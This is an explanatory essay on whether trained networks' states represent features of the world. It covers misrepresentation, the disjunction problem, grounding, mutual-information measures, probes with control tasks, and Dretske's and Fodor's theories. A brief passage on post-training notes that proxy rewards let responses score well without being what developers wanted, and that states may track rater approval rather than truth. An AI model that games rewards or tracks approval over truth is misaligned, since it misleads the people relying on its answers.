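# Whether the states of trained neural networks represent features of the world, and which ones

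## What it means for a network's state to be about something

An artificial neural network is a computer program that gets its abilities from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. During training, some of its internal states begin to vary with features of its input. One state rises when a photograph contains a face, and another rises when the subject of a sentence is plural. Researchers usually call such states representations, which suggests that they are about faces or plurals roughly as a map is about a city. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1970s over what makes a brain state about anything, and much of that argument also applies to networks.

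A unit in an image model is a small calculating element, loosely comparable to a neuron, that produces a number for each image. Suppose one unit's number is high for photographs of horses and for some photographs of cows at night, but low for almost everything else. Several descriptions fit this record. The most natural is that the unit is a horse detector that makes mistakes about cows. But it might detect horses-or-cows-at-night, and do so without error. It might detect a four-legged outline in the pixels, which horses usually produce and cows produce in bad light. Or it might not be about anything, and be only a link in a chain of causes. Testing more images will not settle whether a high number for a cow is a mistake, because these descriptions differ on that question even when they match on which images produce high numbers.

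Real networks contain units like this. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as airfields and hangars. The training set had no labels for objects, yet unit 150 responded strongly to airplanes. On a separate collection of photographs, a simple cut-off on the unit's activity told airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, giving both groups equal weight. Counting the remaining cases as the unit's errors assumes that it is about airplanes. The researchers gave it that label by comparing each unit with 1,825 visual concepts and naming it after the best match, but a best match always exists, whether or not the unit is about anything. They measured each match by the overlap between the image regions where the unit was active and the regions that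 the concept occupied. Unit 150's overlap with airplanes was 9%. The researchers listed matches from 4%, a threshold that *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises as surprisingly low.

### Representation, content and error

A representation, as the term is used here, is an internal state that stands for something and can do so correctly or incorrectly. Its content is what it is about, or the condition under which it is correct. For a unit that detects horses, the content is that a horse is present. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries the content. In this example it is a single unit, but it could also be a direction in activation space (a weighted combination of many units' activity) or a region of that space. *Intro to the Symposium*, by Sprevak and Fallon, summarises the philosopher Fintan Mallory's argument against tying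 the vehicles in language models to any one kind of component.

A representation misrepresents when it is wrong about its own subject, and many philosophers treat the capacity to do this as essential to representation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), a state counts as the belief that today is sunny only if it is false on days that are not sunny. Smoke, by contrast, means fire only if there is a fire. The same encyclopedia's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a patient's spots, which in this sense cannot mean measles unless the patient has measles, and contrasts them with the sentence "Colleen currently has measles", which keeps its meaning when it is false.

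Many states in a trained network track features of the world, meaning that they vary reliably with them, as smoke does with fire. It is harder to show that any of these states have meaning in the way a sentence does, because tracking alone leaves no room for error. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) gives the example of a horse in poor light that activates a state which normally responds to dogs. If a state means whatever causes it, then this one means "dog or badly lit horse", and its response to the horse is not a mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

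We need to find out whether the horse unit has any content and, if so, which content it has. Content is determinate when the facts about a system fit one candidate better than all others. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) consider the traditional worries about determinacy misguided if a theory of content is treated as a scientific explanation rather than as metaphysics. They may be right where a rough specification of content explains enough. Their view helps less with the cow, because whether the unit misrepresents it depends entirely on whether the unit's content is "horse" or "horse or cow at night". The right candidate may also not be a human category. In a 2026 blog post on the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model with an alien training history may have partly or fully alien contents.

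Engineers often mean much less by "representation". In the most permissive usage that *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes, any state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Baker and colleagues do not consider this usage a mistake, and it lets computer scientists study the mathematics of internal states without first settling a philosophical dispute. Landau and Keren also accept the engineering sense, but they object to treating evidence of representation in that sense as evidence of what a model represents in reality.

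### Content of a system's own

The sign "%" means percent and a red octagon means stop because people have agreed to use them that way. If ants crawling over sand happen to trace a word, the marks mean something only when somebody reads them. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this kind of meaning extrinsic, and they call meaning intrinsic if it does not depend on an outside interpreter. Intrinsic meaning can still come from outside the system, since a state's content can depend on its surroundings or its history.

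When a researcher labels a unit "horse", the label is an interpretation of the unit. If the unit is about horses only because of that interpretation, then when it responds to a cow, the only possible error is that the label describes the unit badly. For the unit itself to mistake a cow for a horse, something other than the label must determine when its response is correct.

### How training shapes the states

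Nobody programmed the horse unit into the model. It developed during training, so training is an obvious place to look for such a standard. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a network consists of layers of units joined by connections, each with a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. When an image comes in, each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds them up, applies a simple function to the sum and passes on the result, which is called its activation. Activations change with every new input. The weights, which hold whatever the network has learned, change only during training.

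Training starts from weights that give useless answers. A loss function turns the gap between the network's answer and the desired answer into a single number. The training program then works out, for every weight, how much a slight increase in that weight would raise or lower the loss. This quantity is the gradient, and gradient descent uses it to move each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

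new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient of the loss for that weight)

If increasing a weight would raise the loss, its gradient is positive and the rule reduces the weight. The program repeats this over millions or billions of examples.

The training rule contains no reference to horses. If a trained network has a unit that responds to horses, the most likely reason is that this response helped lower the loss, though it could also be a harmless by-product. If the training set contained no cows at night, training did not select for or against the unit's response to them.

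Language models go through the same procedure with text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The network's layers then revise each vector using the surrounding tokens. In pre-training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the actual next token serves as the right answer. The training text often contains trillions of words. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions.

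Post-training adapts the model for use. Developers first train it on instructions paired with good responses, so it is still learning to match a given text. In training on reward, the model instead produces its own responses and receives a score for them. In the best-known method, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. Further updates make high-scoring responses more probable while keeping the model reasonably close to its earlier behaviour. For tasks with checkable answers, such as programming, an automatic test can supply the score. Both kinds of reward are proxies, so a response can score well without being what the developers wanted.

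These stages matter to the question of what a model's states are about because they set different standards of success. A next-token prediction succeeds if it matches the text, whether or not the text is true. A rater who prefers accurate answers adds a standard that depends on the facts, at least as far as the rater can tell. It doesn't follow that the states of a model with only pre-training are about nothing but tokens. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy, the mistake of treating the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does.

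### The grounding problem

A model trained only on text seems badly placed to have states about anything else. The cognitive scientist Harnad raised a similar worry in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He imagined learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. This would be difficult for someone who already speaks another language, although cryptologists do something similar with ancient scripts by drawing on their first language and experience of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible for someone with no language at all, because each entry would lead only to more words the learner didn't understand.

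Harnad criticized the symbolic AI of his time, programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules according to the symbols' shapes. He argued that the meaning of those symbols depended on the meanings in people's heads. He proposed grounding symbols partly in learned detectors, much like the horse unit, for the features that distinguish horses from mules or donkeys, and he thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning them. Yet Harnad denied that such a detector means anything by itself, because it sorts things into classes but does not supply names that combine by rule into propositions. Theories that grant content to an edge detector in the visual cortex do not require such names.

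Thirty years later, Bender and Koller (2020) applied this worry to language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict how one castaway replies to the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in that castaway's place. It manages small talk, but when the other castaway sends plans for a coconut catapult, it can only reply with a compliment like those it has seen before. When she begs for a way to fight off a bear with some sticks, it cannot help. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and the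 intentions that speakers use them to communicate.

The story mixes a prediction with a claim about meaning. The prediction is that the octopus will eventually give itself away. This looked reasonable when Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, an early language model, and got the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" It looks less reasonable now, because newer models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, as Coelho Mollo and Millière observe. Better performance alone cannot refute the claim about meaning, because the octopus's messages might have no meaning of their own even if the castaways never noticed the switch. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story to include that possibility.

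Coelho Mollo and Millière call the network version of the symbol grounding problem the vector grounding problem. It is the problem of how vectors, which a program handles purely by arithmetic on their values, can refer to things in the world without relying on an interpreter. A symbol's shape is usually arbitrary, whereas training places the vectors for words that occur in similar contexts near one another, so their arrangement reflects how people use the words. But nearness is still a relation among vectors. Adding a camera doesn't remove the difficulty, because an image model receives arrays of pixel values. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the model needs the right learning history before its states represent more than patterns in those arrays.

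"Grounding" has several meanings in this debate, and some of them make the problem look easier than it is. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

- Referential grounding connects a representation, such as the word "dog" or its internal counterpart, to dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to perceptual or motor representations in the same system, such as an image of a dog.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
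- Communicative grounding is the work that two speakers do to settle on a shared use of "dog".
- Epistemic grounding connects the word to stored information about dogs, for instance in a database.

Only referential grounding connects a representation to dogs themselves. The other kinds connect representations to each other, or presuppose speakers whose representations already have content, so they don't explain how any of these representations came to be about dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow a small exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of their role in inference. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that the referential sense is the relevant one but holds that the problem is still unsolved, so identifying this sense isn't enough to show that networks have referential grounding.

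### Why content is less than understanding

If some of a network's states have content, little follows about its mind. Neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to edges, and they can misrepresent them, because some drawings make them fire where no edge exists. These neurons are a standard example of states with content, but nobody thinks an individual neuron understands edges. Understanding in Bender and Koller's sense requires recovering what a speaker intends, and the horse unit would need far less than that to misrepresent a cow as a horse.

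Belief also requires more than representation. Millière and Buckner report a proposal by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein that a belief-like state must track the truth, cohere with other such states, be decodable by the same method across different subjects, and guide what the model produces. A unit could misrepresent a cow as a horse and meet almost none of these conditions. Coelho Mollo and Millière state that representational content entails neither consciousness nor a mind. An argument that language models understand nothing also does not show that their states are about nothing.

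The first evidence that a network's state is about a feature of the world is that the state carries information about that feature. The evidence is stronger if the rest of the network uses that information, so that changing the state changes the output in a fitting way. It is stronger still if the relations among many states match relations among things in the world, and the network's success depends on the match. Training history also matters, since training may have kept a state because it tracks a feature, much as evolution kept hearts because they pump blood. Several interpretations may still fit, in which case one must decide whether the state is about text or the world the text describes, or which of several features that always occurred together in training it represents. A further question is whether the words a model outputs refer to anything. Proxy rewards make all of this evidence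 harder to interpret, because a state that training selected for earning approval may track what raters approve of rather than what is true.

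## Measuring what a state carries information about

A driver can read the fuel level off a gauge because the needle's position depends on how much fuel is in the tank. Informational theories of content start from this kind of dependence. They suit the study of networks because researchers can measure the dependence and it exists whether or not anyone observes it.

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarised the best-known of these theories, which he had published as a book two years earlier. He defined carrying information by a probability:

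A signal r carries the information that s is F if the probability that s is F is 1 given r and less than 1 without r.

On this definition, a gauge reading carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if the reading makes that certain. Dretske also let the definition depend on what the receiver already knows. For example, someone who knows that other pieces block all but two squares can learn where a chess knight is by learning that it is not on one of those two.

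Dretske gave three reasons for requiring certainty. First, if a probability above 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a thing is square (0.91) and the information that it is red (0.91) but not the information that it is both, because the joint probability could be as low as 0.82. Second, with the same threshold, information could be lost along a chain of signals. Two links with a probability of 0.91 each could give the whole chain a probability of only about 0.83, even though each link met the threshold. Third, Dretske saw no threshold below 1 that would preserve the connection between information and knowledge. Someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red and 6 white balls cannot know without looking that the ball is red.

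Requiring certainty seems too strict for any real instrument, since a spring can always break. Dretske replied that people calculate these probabilities with the instrument's normal working conditions held fixed, and he admitted that the choice of conditions is partly pragmatic. The choice of test images has much the same effect for a network. A unit's firing might make it certain that an image shows a horse when the images are all clear daytime photographs, but not when they are photographs in general.

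The dependence must also be lawful. A thermometer in one room carries no information about the room next door, even if both are at 72°F, because its reading would stay the same if the other room cooled. So a match between a unit and a feature in one collection of photographs is not enough if the match is an accident of which photographs someone chose.

Information in Dretske's sense cannot be false, so if there is no horse, nothing carries the information that there is one. A signal also never carries only one piece of information. For example, one that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle. Dretske knew that beliefs differ from information in both respects, and he added a theory of learning to account for the differences.

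### From certainty to bits

Few states in trained networks make anything certain. The airplane unit that Bau and colleagues found separated airplanes from other objects imperfectly, so its firing does not meet Dretske's requirement that a state give what it carries information about a probability of 1, at least on their test photographs. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, considered this requirement a mistake, but not one fatal to the general plan. Later theories relax it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, mention Marius Usher's proposal that a state need only raise the probability of what it carries information about, and other versions based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

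The entropy of a feature T, written H(T), is highest when its possible values are equally likely and zero when one value is certain:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

The sum runs over the possible values t, and the unit of measurement is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing the state R reduces uncertainty about T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

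Here H(T | R) is the uncertainty about T that remains once R is known. If the state and the feature are independent, the mutual information is zero.

Suppose a researcher shows a network 1,000 images, of which 400 are horses, 100 are cows at night and 500 are other things. One unit fires on every horse and every cow at night, and on nothing else. Before anyone looks at the unit, the probability of a horse is 0.4, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. When the unit is silent, the image does not show a horse, so no uncertainty remains. When it fires, the probability of a horse is 400 out of 500, or 0.8, which leaves 0.72 bits. The unit fires half the time, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.36 bits, and the unit carries 0.97 − 0.36 = 0.61 bits about whether the image shows a horse.

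For "horse or cow at night", the starting probability is 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit. The unit's state removes all of it.

| Candidate content | Probability beforehand | Probability when the unit fires | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.61 bits |
| Cow at night | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.11 bits |
| Horse or cow at night | 0.5 | 1 | 1 bit |

If a unit's content is whatever it carries most information about, then this unit is about horses or cows at night, and it never makes a mistake. A unit's mutual information with any feature cannot exceed the entropy of the unit's state, here 1 bit. A yes-or-no feature reaches that limit only if it matches the unit's firing perfectly, so maximising information will always favour a content on which the unit is never wrong, whatever the numbers in the example. Dretske's stricter condition picks the same candidate, because only the disjunction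 has a probability of 1 when the unit fires. Usher's weaker condition excludes none of the three candidates in the table, because firing doubles the probability of each.

Leaving out the awkward images does not help either, because "horse" and "horse or cow at night" apply to exactly the same images among the other 900. The unit therefore carries 0.99 bits about each, and the measure cannot distinguish them.

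Mutual information also doesn't depend on whether a unit fires for a feature or for its absence. A unit that fired for everything except horses would carry as much information about horses as one that fired only for horses. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image. The wearer's visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's, but the wearer reaches left for things on the right, and a natural explanation is that the visual system misrepresents where those things are.

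### Choosing the vehicle

The calculation assumed that a single unit was the right thing to measure. In practice, a researcher has to choose what to measure inside the network, and the usual vocabulary hides this choice. The forum post *What the hell is a representation anyway* points out that researchers use "feature" both for neurons and directions inside the network and for properties of the world outside it.

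A direction in activation space can carry more information about a feature than a single unit does. Suppose a layer has two units, and the images are half horses and half cows. Horses produce the activations (2, 1) or (1, 0) equally often, and cows produce (1, 2) or (0, 1) equally often. If the first unit's activation is 2, the image shows a horse, and if it is 0, the image shows a cow, but if it is 1, the image is equally likely to show either. Each unit alone carries only half a bit about which animal is present. The first activation minus the second is always 1 for a horse and −1 for a cow, so this difference carries the full bit. It corresponds to the direction (1, −1), which a researcher who examined the units one at a time would miss.

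*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a network that judges whether two shapes are the same. There may be no neuron or group of neurons whose activity stands for "the two shapes are the same", but rotating activation space, which describes the same activations along new axes, may reveal an axis or group of axes that does. Rotation changes how information is divided among the axes but not the total in the layer, so the total cannot show which axes are the right ones.

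Many researchers assume that networks encode features as directions, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), earlier philosophical debates about vehicles in neural networks, meaning the structures that carry representational content, anticipated much of the current argument over this hypothesis. One alternative is that the vehicle is a region of activation space, such as a cluster surrounded by other activations. No single cut-off along one direction can separate such a cluster from the activations around it.

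Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues against looking for only one kind of vehicle. Natural languages use both words, which refer to objects, and sentences, which can be true or false, and the brain also seems to have several kinds of vehicle. Mallory suggests that language models have at least two, directions in the space of token vectors and distances between those vectors. Distances can affect what a language model computes next because its attention heads, the parts that let one token's vector draw on others, compare vectors. An older type of network, which compresses a whole text into one running vector, has no operation that makes this comparison, so the same distances could exist there without serving as vehicles. Mallory also distinguishes the content stored in a network's weights from the content of the activations that pass through it.

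Mallory's test for a vehicle is whether the network has an operation that is sensitive to it, and showing that the vehicle carries information is not enough to establish this. If he is right, failing to find a feature in single units, or even in directions, is weak evidence that the network does not represent it. But a researcher who searches more kinds of vehicle is more likely to find a match by chance. Landau and Keren report a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and target properties grows as models get larger. Other researchers had reported that the internal spaces of large models become more alike as the models improve, and suggested that the models were converging on the structure of reality. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for the greater chance of accidental matches, many of these similarities disappeared,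 although some more local ones remained.

### Probes and their controls

Most features are not visible in an activation vector with thousands of entries, so researchers train a probe to find them. As the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes, researchers run a trained model on a set of inputs, record the activations at one place in the model, and label each input with the property of interest. They then train the probe, a second and usually much smaller model, to predict the label from the activations, while leaving the original model unchanged. They usually measure success by the probe's accuracy on new inputs, but that accuracy depends on the choice of probe and labelled data as well as on the original model.

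A probe that outputs probabilities also gives an estimate of mutual information. Apart from sampling error, its average loss in bits is never lower than the uncertainty about the feature that remains once the activations are known. If a feature has an entropy of 0.97 bits and a probe's average loss is 0.5 bits, the activations carry at least 0.47 bits about the feature. A better probe might show that they carry more.

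Goldstein and Levinstein take their main example from the board game Othello. Li and colleagues trained a language model only on lists of moves. They trained probes to read from the model's activations whether each square of the board was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that if representing the world means carrying information about it, nothing special prevents language models from doing so.

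They also raise an alternative explanation for the probe's accuracy. The activations might record only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned enough about Othello during its own training to work out the board from those moves.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this risk. They studied probes that predicted each word's part of speech, choosing from 45 tags, from the states of ELMo, an early language model. They also made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might get tag 17 wherever it appeared. A probe can succeed at the control task only by memorising each word's tag, because the tags don't reflect grammar. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

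A linear probe, which only weights and adds activations, scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags of the control task. The difference, 26.0 points, is its selectivity. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags. Its selectivity was 4.5 points, so its success on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Shrinking the extra layer to 10 units left accuracy on parts of speech at 97.2% and raised selectivity to 16.6 points.

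The control can also change which layer of a network looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which helps a probe memorise.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) rejected the reasoning behind small probes. They argued that the best probe for measuring mutual information is the most accurate one, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate. On this view, a probe learning the task is no different from the activations encoding the answer, since the probe can predict the label only from information in the activations.

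Pimentel and colleagues then concluded that a network's activations never carry more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does, because processing cannot create information. Likewise, an image's pixels carry at least as much information about horses as any unit the network computes from them. Mutual information therefore cannot show the benefit of a horse unit, which must be that it makes the information easier to use.

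Baker and colleagues explain this with the retina. Its signals contain information about which object a person is looking at, but later stages of the brain must process them heavily before a simple rule can identify the object. Many researchers treat a feature as being in a usable format if a linear probe can recover it. They limit the probe to approximate the limits of whatever reads the activations inside the network. But they are guessing what those limits are, and a network's later layers are not linear.

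Another way to make the measurement more informative is to estimate what the activations add to a simpler baseline. Pimentel and colleagues compared vectors from BERT, a language model that takes the surrounding sentence into account, with vectors that depended only on the word itself. BERT gave higher estimates of information about parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages they tested. For the grammatical relations between words, it did better in every language, but by at most 12%. A probe could therefore reach high accuracy on parts of speech mainly because the part of speech of most words is fairly clear without context. *Conditional probing* (2021) extends the same idea to information that a limited probe can use. It gives the probe the baseline and the activations together, and measures how much better the probe does than with the baseline alone.

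Researchers also probe an untrained copy of the network, with random weights, to see how much of the result depends on training. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) applied this comparison to the control task and found that accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially when the untrained network replaced the trained one. If that accuracy measured only the probe's ability to memorise, it should not depend on which network supplied the activations. High accuracy on a control task can therefore partly reflect how clearly the activations identify each word, so selectivity is not purely a measure of the probe.

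If a simple probe succeeds on a trained network, fails on an untrained one and beats the baseline, that is good evidence that training made the feature easy to read at that point in the network. None of these controls tests whether the researcher chose the right label. In the example with 1,000 images, a probe trained to find horses from the unit's activity would be right 90% of the time, and its 100 errors would all be cows at night. A probe trained to find cows at night as well as horses would be right every time.

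### Dretske's answer to the disjunction problem

The simplest causal theory holds that a state means whatever causes it as a matter of law. It faces the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor made famous in 1984, because it leaves no room for mistakes. Boghossian points out in *Naturalizing Content* that a thought about cows can have a cause other than a cow even when no mistake occurs, as when thinking about platypuses leads someone to think about cows. Similarly, a question about what jockeys ride might activate a language model's horse state.

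One response is to count only what causes the state under normal conditions, such as good light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two of Fodor's objections to this. First, if only horses activate a state in good light, the state might mean "horse in good light" rather than "horse". Second, even if it means "horse" in good light, that doesn't explain why it keeps that meaning in the dark, where both horses and cows activate it.

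Dretske's own solution was that learning fixes a structure's content. A child learns what a bird is by seeing birds and other things and being corrected, until some structure in the child's brain responds to the information that a thing is a bird. If the child later sees an airplane and says "bird", the child is wrong, because the airplane has activated a structure that developed to carry information about birds and still has that content.

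Dretske also considered the objection that a child's learned state for water might be about oxygen instead, since everything the child learns to call water contains oxygen. He answered that one could test the child with rust or air, which contain oxygen but which the child would not call water. This test rules out contents that are too broad, meaning that they cover things the child doesn't respond to. It doesn't rule out "horse or cow at night" as the content of the horse unit, because that unit responds to every horse and every cow at night.

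Fodor objected that nothing marks the point where learning ends. A child uses a word correctly and incorrectly for years, and may never stop learning. This objection is weaker for a network, whose weights stop changing at a definite moment, although a model trained in several stages has several such moments. His other objection is harder to answer. If a cow at night had appeared just before training ended, it would have activated the unit too, so on that evidence the unit learned to respond to horses or cows at night.

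A defender of Dretske could reply that training would have corrected the response. If the image had been labeled "cow", the next update would have made "horse" less likely. But that correction depends on a label that a person chose. Fodor objected that such a theory relies on what the teacher meant the pupil to learn, when it was supposed to explain content without assuming any. His objection also applies to networks whose labels concern something other than the feature in question. Bau and colleagues' network learned from scene labels, so no label corrected its airplane unit for responding to something that was not an airplane. Theories of function are meant to replace the teacher's intention with facts about which effects of a state led training to keep it.

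*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) describes Dretske as "a witness to the difficulty rather than a solution to it". That is fair to his definition of information, which he never offered as a complete theory of representation. Whether it is fair to his account of learning depends on whether a history of correction can set a standard without a teacher's intentions.

Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory requires neither a learning period nor certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes it as a theory about mental terms for natural kinds, groupings found in nature such as species and chemical substances. A term refers to the kind whose members are most efficient at causing it. The theory therefore depends on how often a horse makes the unit fire, whereas mutual information and Dretske's definition depend on how reliably firing indicates a horse. Suppose that 150 of the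 500 other images show cows in daylight. Horses make the unit fire every time, but cows do so in only 100 of 250 cow images, or 40%. If the theory applied to units, this unit would refer to horses, and its response to a cow would be an error.

The theory favors "horse" over "horse or cow at night" because it considers only natural kinds. Cows at night also make the unit fire every time, so the two would otherwise tie. Airplanes are not a natural kind either, so the theory doesn't determine what Bau and colleagues' airplane unit represents.

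### Fodor's repair by asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution looks at how a state's causes depend on each other. Cows at night activate the horse state because they look like horses. If horses did not activate it, cows at night wouldn't either. If cows at night stopped activating it, perhaps because the viewer got better eyesight, horses still would. Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia sets out, a state means "horse" if:

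- it is a law that horses cause the state;
- anything else that causes the state does so only because horses do, and horses do not depend on those other causes in the same way;
- this dependence holds at a single time and is not just a matter of how the links arose.

The last condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. The dogs salivated at a bell only because food had already made them salivate, but their salivation does not mean food.

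The theory is attractive for studying networks because it concerns what would happen if a link were broken, and a researcher can break links in a network. The researcher would have to disable connections in the finished network until horses no longer activated the unit, then check whether cows at night still did. The reverse test would disable connections until cows at night no longer activated the unit, then check whether horses still did. Retraining the network without horses would be the wrong test, because the last condition concerns the network as it is now.

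The result might not favour Fodor. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that the mechanism linking a state to what it means usually includes parts that the state's other causes don't use, so removing those parts breaks that link and leaves the others working. For instance, horses in daylight might activate the horse unit through earlier units that respond to manes and coats, while cows at night activate it through units that respond to dark outlines. Disabling the mane and coat units would then stop daylight horses from activating the horse unit, but not cows at night. Whether a particular network has such separate routes is an empirical question, and gradient descent does not rule them out.

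Direct manipulation causes another problem for Fodor's theory. Adams and Aizawa point out in their Stanford Encyclopedia entry that an electrode can activate almost any brain state, and its power to do so does not depend on horses or dogs. A programmer can likewise set any unit in a network to any value, which breaks the second condition for every unit. The theory could exclude causes that bypass the normal input, but the reason for excluding them must not already assume what the unit is about.

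Even causes that reach the network through its input raise a difficulty, because a horse can affect an image network only through an array of pixels. If the relevant pixel patterns stopped activating the unit, horses would stop activating it too. But if horses changed their appearance, the old patterns would still activate it. Horses' ability to activate the unit therefore depends on the patterns' ability to do so, and not the reverse, so the theory seems to imply that the unit represents pixel patterns rather than horses.

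Fodor replied to the human version of this objection that almost any sight or sound can make a person think of a cow, given suitable background beliefs. The list of sensory patterns that can do this is therefore open-ended, and he did not allow an open-ended list to be the meaning of a simple mental symbol. Boghossian accepts this reply only provisionally. The reply is weaker still for an image network with fixed weights and a fixed input size, because the network accepts a finite, though enormous, number of possible pixel arrays, and its weights determine which of them activate the unit.

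Boghossian's main objection concerns things that nobody can tell apart. He imagines a substance, ABC, that differs from water only in ways that show up inside black holes, where no human could survive to test it. Anything that breaks the link between water and thoughts of water also breaks the link between ABC and those thoughts, and vice versa. The dependence is therefore mutual, so on this theory the thoughts cannot be about water alone. Boghossian finds this implausible, because people can surely mean one thing by a word even if they cannot distinguish it from another.

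Fodor tried adding a requirement that a thing must actually have caused the state in the past. This excludes ABC if it exists only on Pluto, but not if lakes and rivers contain traces of it. It also prevents a simple concept from being about unicorns, which have never caused anything. A network faces the same problem when a photograph of a horse and one of a model horse match pixel for pixel. Fodor's requirement would exclude model horses from the unit's content if the network had never received a picture of one, but a few such pictures would be enough to include them.

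The underlying doubt is about where the dependence comes from. Saying that cows at night activate the state because the viewer mistakes them for horses already assumes that the state means "horse", and Fodor needed an explanation that did not mention meaning. For a network, the explanation may be that training built a detector that worked on horses, and cows at night happen to share enough of the pattern to activate it. But if this history is what makes horses the more basic cause, then the history seems to determine what the state means, which Fodor wanted present dependence to do.

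### The problem in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers often study trained networks by looking for units or directions that respond to recognisable features. The online dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues that this research inherits the disjunction problem because its methods are mostly correlational. To find a network's representation of horses, a researcher will look for a vector that becomes active when, and only when, horses are involved. If the network sometimes mistakes a cow at night for a horse, its real horse vector will fail that test. The researcher may then conclude that the vector represents several unrelated things, when it represents horses and the network sometimes activates it by mistake.

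One speaker in the dialogue compares a language model that outputs "the earth is flat" to a false sentence in Wikipedia. The sentence is false because readers interpret it as a claim about the earth. Next-token prediction may not give the model a standard of its own, since "flat" can be the right prediction in many texts.

A commenter on the dialogue instead proposes judging whether someone has misidentified an animal by what they predict about it. Suppose the horse state leads someone to predict confidently that a flashlight will reveal a horse, and it reveals a cow. Then both the prediction and the state were wrong. But if the state leads them to predict a 50% chance of brown fur and a 50% chance of black and white patches, the state may mean "horse or cow at night".

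This reply improves on correlation because it gives the two contents different consequences. It works best for networks whose predictions can be compared directly with the world or with data. The dialogue mentions a network that removes noise from images. If it receives a noisy picture of a cow at night and restores it as a horse, the result differs measurably from the original photograph. The reply is harder to apply to a classifier that outputs only the label "horse". That output is wrong only if the label means "horse" and not "horse or cow at night", and deciding which it means is the same problem the reply was meant to solve.

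Even with the noise-removing network, a bad prediction does not show which state was wrong. The unit might have wrongly signalled "horse", or it might have correctly signalled "horse or cow at night" and later layers treated that signal as "horse". *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a case where more of the mechanism is known. A network almost follows a procedure in which one internal variable stands for whether two shapes are the same. For one pair of different shapes, the part of the network that plays this variable's role takes the value for "same", and the network gives the wrong answer. It is natural to say that this part misrepresents the shapes, because its role is already clear.

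Some philosophers would leave error out of the test. Harding proposed in 2023 that a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property and can misrepresent it. He included the second requirement because he thought representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops that requirement on the grounds that neither explains anything without the rest of the system. That may be a good reason not to use error as a test of whether a state represents, but it leaves open whether the horse unit misrepresents the cow, which depends on what the later layers do with the unit's signal.

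## Testing whether the network uses the state

Later layers might not use the horse unit's signal. If every connection leading out of the unit had a weight of zero, the unit would still carry information about horses, and a probe could still read it, but the network's output would be the same if the unit fired at random. Calling the unit a representation of horses would then explain nothing the network does, and the unit's response to a cow at night would have no consequences that could make it a mistake.

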